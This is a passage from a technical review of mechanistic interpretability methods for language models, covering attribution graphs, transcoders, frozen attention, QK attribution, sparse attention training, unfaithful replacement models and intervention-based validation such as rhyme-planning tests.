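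Ameisen and colleagues also report evidence for their graphs. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. A feature's influence on the logits predicted how much ablating it would affect the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the logits did.

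These results could hold even if the predicted magnitudes were far off. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for true effects of 1, 5 and 20 would have a perfect correlation. Influence ignores signs, so the researchers compared it only with the absolute size of each change.

Their ablation method also makes part of the test easy to pass. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its changed output at each one while the model runs could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, they use a method they call constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them at those values, and let the model run normally only after the last layer in the range. In the ablation test, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two.

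Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the "Rome" logit. With attention frozen, A reaches B through the same fixed weights that the researchers used to calculate the edge, so removing A has to lower B's input by about the predicted amount. If the patched range ends at the layer where B reads its input, the match is guaranteed. The experiment really tests only the predicted changes in C and the logit, because those effects pass through MLPs whose outputs can change. Some of the 0.72 probably comes from direct connections like the one from A to B.

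In one addition problem, the attribution graph showed which part of the answer would change but not what it would change to. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", one set of features handles the last digits and another handles the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 disrupted the last digit but left the approximate size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

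### Why steering takes large multiples

Researchers steer a model by changing a feature's activation to see whether the output changes as expected. Setting the feature to zero often isn't enough. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply activations by −1, and sometimes by a much larger factor. To activate a feature that was off, they often use values well above its normal range. They think this is because an experiment captures only part of a mechanism, even when the feature plays the role the graph assigns it.

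One cause is that many features contribute to the same target. Suppose six features each contribute 0.5, for a total of 3. Setting one of them to zero removes only 0.5. To cancel the whole 3 through that feature alone, a researcher has to multiply its activation by −5, which changes its contribution from 0.5 to −2.5. This is why Ameisen and colleagues usually steer groups of similar features together. In one experiment, where the model completed an acronym with "DAG", reversing a group that promotes an "A" in second place hardly changed the output, but multiplying it by −5 did. The group had only one feature, and it acted on the output mainly through another group.

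Constrained patching can also miss part of a feature's effect. It changes the feature's output only up to the last layer in the range and overwrites some of the indirect effects within that range. The researchers usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result less surprising.

Flat regions may be another cause, since a small push along some directions does almost nothing. *Finding features in transformers* reports that directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn features from activations alone, needed much larger pushes to have an effect than a contrastive English-to-Mandarin direction did. In this they behaved much like random directions. The comparison doesn't cover transcoder features, but it shows that a feature with a sensible label may still have a weak effect.

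Suppressing one feature can change a model's answer while suppressing a similar one has no visible effect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to the word "green". Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the second left that answer unchanged but changed the answer to a question about green's hexadecimal colour code.

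They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the effective feature from each of ten groups of three to five lookalikes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and its main downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. These preliminary results from a small test suggest that where a feature's output goes is a better guide to its effect than the texts that activate it.

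Large multiples make the result harder to interpret. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so multiplying it by −5 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. A change in the output then shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how much it contributed at its normal value.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can also have a weak effect because another component takes over, as the backup attention head does in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. Ameisen and colleagues raise the same possibility for components that are inactive on the original prompt.

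Suppose a main feature has activation 1 and adds 1.0 to the "Rome" logit. It also suppresses a backup feature, whose preactivation is 0.9 minus the main feature's activation, or −0.1. The backup has a threshold of zero, so it is off. Reducing the main feature by 5 percent leaves the backup off and lowers the logit by 0.05, as a linear forecast predicts. Removing the main feature completely raises the backup's activation to 0.9. If the backup adds 0.8 to the logit per unit of activation, it restores 0.72, so the logit falls by 0.28 instead of the predicted 1.0.

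The backup has zero slope at the operating point, so no derivative taken there reveals it. The attribution graph also omits it because it is inactive. The local replacement model can represent the backup if the transcoder has learned a feature for it. But both the ablation test and the perturbation tests held attention patterns fixed, so they would not detect a backup head that works by attending to different tokens.

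Removing one feature may change the output little because other features compensate for the loss or because they were already contributing to the same effect. The other features' activations can distinguish these cases, since they rise after the ablation if the features are compensating and stay about the same if they were already contributing.

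## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information each head moved between token positions, which depends on the head's OV matrix. It doesn't show why the head attended to those positions, which depends on its QK matrix. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts, because determining where to attend was the main step in the computation.

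### "Sally" and "B"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit, which shows that the model copied the name. The model copied "Sally" rather than another earlier word because "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time, and the current token is "Aunt" again. This match on "Aunt" directed the attention, but it is missing from the graph. Researchers call attention heads that make this kind of match induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this behaviour in two-layer models without MLPs, so on this prompt the newer method explains less than the older one.

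The missing explanation of attention matters more when readers cannot guess it. When the model is asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" token and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that are active on the correct option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer.

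Freezing can also make a word look unimportant. When the 18-layer research model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

### A stage with adjustable gain

An attention head is like an amplifier stage whose gain depends on a second signal. The input is the information at the position the head reads, the gain is the attention weight, and the query and key together act as the second signal. A linear model with frozen attention patterns captures how the head's output responds to the input, but omits how it responds to changes in the query and key.

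Leach's diode attenuator is a circuit of this kind. With a 21 mV input, raising its control current from 0.1 to 1 mA lowers the output from 1 mV to 0.10 mV. A model with the gain fixed at 1/21 predicts how the output changes with the input, but it has no input for the control current, so it can't explain why the output fell.

An engineer could add the control current as a second input with its own derivative, but this works only for small changes. For the change from 0.1 to 1 mA, the derivative predicts that the fraction passed will fall by 0.41, which is more than its starting value of 0.048. Attention heads have a similar problem, because the derivative of a saturated attention weight is close to zero even when a large change would alter where the head attends.

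### Why the usual intervention tests don't reveal the gap

Ameisen and colleagues' intervention tests also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out the same effects as the graph.

Suppose that, in the multiple-choice question, one head gives a weight of 0.90 to option B and 0.05 to each of the other two, and adds 4 times each weight to the logit of that option's letter. The head adds 4 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 3.4 more to the logit of "B" than to that of "A". If a researcher removes the "correct answer" feature and lets the model recompute its attention, the three weights might become equal, and the difference would fall to 0. With the patterns frozen, the head still gives B a weight of 0.90, so the difference stays at 3.4. The graph also predicts no change through this head, so its prediction matches the measurement even though both miss the effect of the feature that determined the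 answer.

Ordinary activation patching would reveal the effect because it lets every later attention pattern change, but it would not show which property of the option made the head attend to it.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention scores to the graphs. Before the softmax, a score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query position's vector if the key position's vector stays fixed, and vice versa. Write each vector as a sum of features, where zₐ and z_b are activations and dₐ and d_b are the features' vectors:

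xᵢ = Σₐ zₐ dₐ + rest

xⱼ = Σ_b z_b d_b + rest

Substituting these into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b (dₐ W_QK d_bᵀ) / √d + terms that involve the rest

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. The "rest" contains a constant bias and whatever the features don't reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. It is exact for the score, except that they linearize the normalization before the head. It credits each product to the pair of features, so it doesn't need to split the credit between the two factors, as the half rule does for gates.

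In this example with invented numbers, the query position is the second "Aunt" and the key position is "Sally". The table shows each pair's contribution to the score, with activations in brackets.

| Query side | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1.5) | "Any name" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "An aunt's or uncle's name comes next" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Constant (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

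The total score is 4.0, and three quarters of it comes from one pair. If the only other position holds a name such as "Tom", which has only the "any name" feature, its score is 1.0. The softmax then gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, both names would score 1.0 and get a weight of 0.50.

Real lists are much longer. With about a hundred active features at each position, each head has about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Some lists are still easy to read. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies features shared across layers, one pair was much stronger than all the others.

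### Which heads carried the edge?

An attention score is worth explaining only if its head contributed to the answer. Standard attribution graphs don't show whether it did, because each edge adds up the effects of every route between two features. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an effect that crosses five attention layers can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, not counting different token positions.

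Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. A head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading, is then

zₛ zₜ (dₛ W_OV dₜᵀ) Aₜₛ

where s is the source feature, t is the target, and Aₜₛ is the head's weight from the target's position to the source's.

The drawback of this change is that these features don't replace the MLPs, so the edges through MLPs now come from gradients and may be valid only for very small changes from the prompt. The researchers had also tried adding features for attention outputs while keeping the transcoders, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

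### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For "Aunt Sally", the new graphs show both stages of the match. At the first "Sally" token, heads attend back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query interacts with a "title preceding a name" feature in the key. This marks "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is an aunt's or uncle's name.

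To test the second stage, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only where they entered the keys of the important heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This test is more specific than removing the features everywhere, because it leaves the information that the heads copy unchanged. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so some of those other heads had probably been compensating. Freezing attention in a test can therefore make an intervention look more effective than it is.

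In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to B because of "correct answer" features in the keys. These features interact with a constant term in the query, which gives the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. They also interact with features that indicate a multiple-choice answer comes next. The researchers supported this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. But they couldn't fully explain how those features arise at "1945", because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

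When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads, called concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and discordance heads do so if they don't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Much the same "banana" features contribute to the answer whether the colour is yellow or red, so a graph that doesn't separate the heads can't show why yellow leads to "Yes" and red to "No".

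Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers at intervals of five interacts with the "5", and the model answers "Yes" with no clear sign that it computed the sum first.

Each case study covers a single prompt, so they show that the method can find mechanisms that are missed when attention patterns are frozen, but not how often it succeeds.

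### What a score can't explain

The decomposition covers the attention scores but not the softmax, which makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. If the "Sally" example had a second aunt, "Ruth", whose score was also 4.0, the table for "Sally" would stay the same, but the weight on "Sally" would drop from 0.95 to 0.49. A researcher therefore also has to examine the other positions' scores to explain why a head attended to one position. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores, but they have to look by hand for the ones that significantly affect the weight.

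The largest contribution to an attention score may not affect where the head attends. If some pair adds 5 to the score of every position, it will be at the top of every list, but removing it would leave the softmax weights unchanged. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* partly addresses this by splitting the query and the key each into an average part and a specific part, which gives four terms. Ignoring the effects of position, the two terms with the average key are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax, so only the other two can affect where the head attends.

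Position also complicates the analysis, because many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the matrix in the formula changes with the distance between them. Kamath and colleagues left this out of their analysis of induction, although it might determine which of two aunts' names the model outputs.

A list of pairs for one prompt also doesn't show how a head behaves on other prompts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs suggested that it would do this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but it attends strongly only up to 1986. They also re-examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions in the texts on which it was most active. It seems to have the more general role of copying whatever content the model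 has marked as relevant.

Finally, several heads may act jointly, in which case no single head's list explains the behaviour. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each move information through a weighted mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute layer usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that some of the model's own attention features are spread over several heads, but a year later Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

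### Tracing attention without a replacement model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the softmax in the explanation. Their method, ACC++, works on the original model and needs only one forward pass. For each head in the circuit, it takes four steps:

1. Choose a pair of positions between which the head attends.
2. Write the residual stream at the query position as the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.
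3. Use singular value decomposition to split the head's QK matrix into paired directions, one for the query and one for the key. Every combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove them from the top down, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

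A candidate that adds 5 to every attention score gets no credit, because removing it leaves the attention weight unchanged. A similar procedure finds the signals at the key position. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then repeats the steps for each earlier head that supplied a signal.

An earlier version, ACC, used a linear substitute for the softmax. On the indirect object task, using the real softmax and more precise candidates reduced the average circuit from 7,086 edges to 215 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. The smaller circuits still meet the criterion that removing their signals redirects the head's attention. This criterion doesn't measure the effect on the model's answer, but Franco and colleagues also found that removing some of the signals often affected task performance.

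Looking only at what a head copies would miss differences that are visible in the signals. In GPT-2 Small, the same head copies the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the opening phrase. When the name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", the head finds it through a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated system describes as the second item in a parallel pair. When the name comes first, the head uses more general cues about sentence structure.

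The system found descriptions that fit better than chance for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive because a language model both wrote and judged them.

Unlike a transcoder graph with frozen attention, ACC++ explains why heads attend but doesn't trace back through MLPs. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it shows that an MLP in Gemma 2 2B adds a signal at the last token, which makes a later head attend to "Dallas" and copy "Austin". It doesn't show what caused the MLP to produce that signal.

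Other researchers are trying to cover both kinds of layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace attention layers with many small, sparsely active units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these units with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that direct each unit's attention. Luger and colleagues object that each unit can write in only one direction, so a behaviour such as induction, which has to copy many different words, is split among many units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks up the weight matrices, including those for queries and keys. It traces one query in a small model partly to an earlier attention layer, which supplied information about a closing bracket.

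### Training attention to be sparse

Researchers can retrain a model to use a simpler attention pattern instead of explaining a complicated one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) adds an on/off gate to every connection between two token positions in every head. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and key, and a closed gate makes the connection exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error at or below a chosen limit.

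| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections still active | 0.22 percent | 0.44 percent |
| Prediction loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so the loss rose slightly. In a typical GPT-2 head, most tokens no longer read from any position. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model.

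The attribution graphs also became easier to trace. Accounting for 90 percent of an edge in the original GPT-2 took, on average, 16.1 times as many connections between positions and 3.4 times as many heads as in the sparse version. Finding which connections carried the edges took minutes per graph in the sparse version instead of hours, because closed gates contribute nothing.

Sparsity leaves fewer attention heads to examine, but it doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token. For "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues found that five heads carried 80 percent of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. They then traced the queries and keys of those five heads and found that features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, while features for bracketed words drove the queries.

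They consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found for a French version of the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the agreement is only partial. In Claude, suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large", whereas in the sparse GPT-2 those features acted through the keys. The models and prompts differ, so each account could be right for its own model. Retraining may also have changed the mechanism, so a circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 needs a separate test before anyone can attribute it to the original model.

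## Can a replacement model give the right output through the wrong mechanism?

It can, because training optimizes a transcoder to reproduce the MLP's outputs with few active features, and many different computations can do that. On a single prompt, the error constants make the local replacement model's logits match the original model's regardless of how the transcoder works. Researchers have built small networks in which a transcoder matches the outputs but gets the computation wrong, and they have found signs of the same problem in language models.

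### Two functions that agree on the training data

Suppose one output of an MLP is ReLU(x), where x measures how French a text is. Another input, y, measures how many accented letters the text contains, and x equals y in every training text. A transcoder that computes ReLU(y) then has no training error, although the MLP doesn't use y.

On a prompt where x and y are both 3, the MLP and the transcoder both output 3. The error constant is therefore zero, but the attribution graph attributes the whole output to y. If a researcher lowers y to 1, the MLP still outputs 3 while the transcoder outputs 1. If the researcher lowers x to 1 instead, the MLP outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 3. If the transcoder's output were 2.5 on the original prompt, an error constant of 0.5 would correct the total but leave the wrong dependence on y.

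Similarly, a 655-ohm resistor could replace the diode without changing the circuit's operating point, but it would respond differently from the diode if the supply changed.

Tangent slopes can distinguish the MLP from the transcoder even where their outputs agree. At x = y = 3, the slopes with respect to x and y are 1 and 0 for the MLP, and 0 and 1 for the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues hope that varied training text and the requirement to match every layer, rather than only the final output, will keep a transcoder's mechanisms similar to the original model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step, and so are probably the same algorithm. It then shows that a transcoder can still use the wrong mechanism within a single step.

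### A transcoder that memorized an example

Olah's network takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Trained on random inputs with many zero entries, a transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for the positive side of each entry and one for the negative side. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical copies of p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

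p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

This "datapoint feature" detects p as a whole and outputs p. The features for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer activated on p. The network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized p even though the network hadn't.

The sparsity penalty encourages memorization because the true computation needs three active features on p, while the datapoint feature needs only one. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. Ordinary training text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences, but the experiment doesn't show how often transcoders memorize them.

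With λ = 1 and b = 2, the datapoint feature alone gives the following outputs for the first three entries.

| Input | Original network | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Other features can handle the last input. The second row is the problem for circuit tracing because lowering one entry lowers all three outputs. A graph for p would show each output depending on entries unrelated to it.

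### Training on derivatives

Olah's proposed cure is Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for differences between the tangent slopes of the transcoder and those of the MLP:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two Jacobians. At p, the original network's Jacobian for the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's Jacobian is all ones. They differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6.

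Calculating the full matrices for every token would take a lot of compute. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, each matrix would contain 16.8 million numbers. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the right penalty on average. If the vector's entries are randomly +1 or −1, two of the eight possible vectors in the example give a penalty of 12 and the other six give 4, for an average of 6.

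In the toy problem, the penalty removed the datapoint feature and left the features for the repeated entries slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and points out two difficulties:

- A transcoder can match the slopes without matching the mechanism. For example, 10 · ReLU(x − 0.999) is only 0.01 at x = 1 but has a slope of 10, so it changes the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the output or to a penalty on activation size. A penalty closer to a count of active features makes this trick less attractive.
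- A perfect match may be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain weak traces of those other things, which a good transcoder should ignore.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't train with it, but they measured how well ordinary transcoders match the slopes by treating each Jacobian as a list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. By this measure, the datapoint feature in the example scores 0.58. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored only about 0.3. Its neuron features, which each closely match a single neuron, also scored about 0.3 on their own, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.

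These low scores are worrying, though part of the mismatch may be the weak traces that Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore. Transcoders also do better than sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, in at least one test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sparse sum of known vectors. On average, a transcoder's output vectors were 53 percent more similar to these known vectors than a sparse autoencoder's were. The comparison doesn't test whether the right inputs activate the features.

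### Copenhagen and Denmark

Cross-layer transcoders can diverge from the original model's mechanism more easily than per-layer transcoders can, because a feature in an early layer can supply part of a much later layer's output. In the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

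Suppose a Copenhagen feature in layer 1 adds one unit of "Denmark" to the residual stream, and a feature in layer 2 reads "Denmark" and adds one unit of "Copenhagen". In the replacement model, a single cross-layer feature can write both units, so the outputs of both layers are correct. If a researcher removes "Denmark" between the layers, the original layer 2 adds nothing, but the cross-layer feature still adds "Copenhagen".

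The usual sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. If every activation, decoder length and constant equals 1, the penalty for the two-feature version is 2 · tanh(1) = 1.52. The shortcut's single feature has two decoder vectors with a combined length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2) = 0.89.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows a replacement model doing this on a small network with a known circuit. The network's first layer computes whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and its second layer computes whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output using a lookup table of first-layer features and no second-layer features. Per-layer transcoders kept the two steps. The network had only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table was unusually easy to learn.

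The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders didn't show this imbalance. The two designs also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" when reciting a software licence. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for "sell". The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and suggests a memorized lookup. The verb-list features also respond to other lists, and steering them changes the output. This favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true circuit.

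Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The correlations were between −0.59 and −0.93.

Cross-layer transcoders usually have better replacement scores, but those scores depend on how much influence comes from error nodes, not on whether the features act in the right order. Collapsing a chain of features into one can also be legitimate. If several layers only strengthen the same concept, one feature describes them well, and a researcher is less likely to lose track of the path when the transcoder misses a step.

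Transcoders may also replace one algorithm with another. The multi-laboratory report that Lindsey and colleagues introduced gives addition as an example. Other researchers found evidence that models arrange numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show lookup-table features for combinations of digits. The report calls this "shattering" the geometry. Ameisen and colleagues think that the two accounts are compatible and that their features represent more and less precise versions of the same method.

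### Features that a known name switches off

An attribution graph can omit the reason for an answer even if the transcoder is accurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Michael Jordan's name suppresses "can't answer" features. Suppose one of these features receives +1.0 from the question and −1.5 from the name. Its preactivation is −0.5, so its activation and all its outgoing edges are zero. The graph therefore leaves out both the feature and the −1.5 input that allowed the model to answer.

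This matters most when the model invents an answer. A familiar name may have switched off the features that would have made the model decline to answer, and a graph of active features can't show that.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they suspect it matters. Finding an important one without a hypothesis is harder, because nearly all of the transcoder's millions of features are inactive on any given prompt. Besides comparing known with invented names, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that a single ablation would switch on.

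Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. To remove accidental connections, researchers give more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so this weighting would remove a connection the researchers need.

### A refusal behind error nodes

In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user writes to Claude 3.5 Haiku with scrambled spelling and capital letters, asking for malware that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. The graph shows refusal features where the model's reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model recognized the request.

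They aren't surprised, because the text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. But unusual prompts are often the ones researchers want to explain. The joint report says error nodes hide the important circuits in many other cases too.

An error node marks where the replacement model fails to reproduce the original model's activations. A datapoint feature or a collapsed chain can reduce that error while giving a false explanation, and it looks like any other part of the graph. A graph with fewer error nodes is therefore more complete, but not necessarily more accurate.

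### Graphs as hypotheses

The main defence of attribution graphs is that researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues could usually confirm that features had the expected effects. But they call this validation very coarse, because they changed groups of features together and mostly checked the direction of the effect. Their more detailed perturbation measurements showed that predictions get much worse over many layers.

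Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a much larger test, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. Their software groups the features in a graph by concept, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", based on how the features respond to a few related prompts. To change an answer from one state capital to another, they suppressed the groups for the first state and amplified those for the second. They left attention free to change. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the start of the intended answer.

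| Task | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 percent | 7.6 percent |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 percent | 1.1 percent |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer. Birardi and Paulo also tried the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of label, and these changed only 4.2 percent of the state capitals. So the labels contain information that influence alone doesn't.

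This is good evidence that the groups represent the concepts they are named after. It is weaker evidence for the edges, because amplifying "Texas" doesn't test whether "Dallas" features normally activate it. The default multiplier was also 20, and the researchers searched for a better one when a swap failed.

Shi and colleagues grade such evidence on six levels, from showing that a feature is present to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top level require an intervention. A feature that is easy to describe may play no part in the computation. Sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

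### Does the model plan its rhymes?

Planning is a useful test because a graph can easily make a model seem to plan more than it does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ends the second line with "rabbit", and a "rabbit" feature controls both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

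Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen 3 models and separated two claims:

- In forward planning, the model represents a word or idea in advance, and this representation causes it to produce the word later.
- In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Being able to read a future word from the activations establishes neither, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a probe could predict every future token of a model that always outputs the same token.

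In the larger Qwen models, the graphs show features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features make the model attend back to that position and copy the rhyme sound. Such a graph is compatible with both kinds of planning. The model could have generated the whole second line to lead up to the rhyme, or the rhyme could have started to affect its output only near the end.

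To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those from another couplet at 7 times their usual strength. In the larger models, about 40 percent of the resulting lines ended in the other couplet's rhyme. This is a sizeable effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time without intervention.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the second lines the model wrote with and without the intervention. They removed the last word of each line and asked the model to complete it while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned backward, it should have been more likely to produce the new rhyme after the line written with the intervention. It was about equally likely to do so after either line. Changing the rhyme features altered the earlier words, but apparently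 not in a way that prepared for the rhyme.

The intervention supported the path from the rhyme features to the final word, but not the more impressive interpretation. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific upcoming words, such as "night" before "in the night". Steering with these features sometimes made larger models write a suitable phrase around the word. However, the researchers chose the multipliers by hand, and their rules for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so a weak effect could be partly due to how they intervened.

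The model had shown short-range planning when choosing between "a" and "an". On this task, multiplying the features for the planned word improved the model's answers, while multiplying randomly selected active features as a control did not.

The results also vary between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations. In Gemma 3, the probes did better at the line break than at the next position, and the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. By Hanna and Ameisen's definitions, the probe results are compatible with planning but don't demonstrate it.

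### Neurons or learned features?

Tracing the model's own neurons avoids the problem of an unfaithful transcoder. Linearizing the neurons still introduces errors, but the units are known to exist in the model. A graph that includes every neuron also has no error nodes for the MLPs. The neuron circuits described earlier show that neuron graphs can be small for some tasks.

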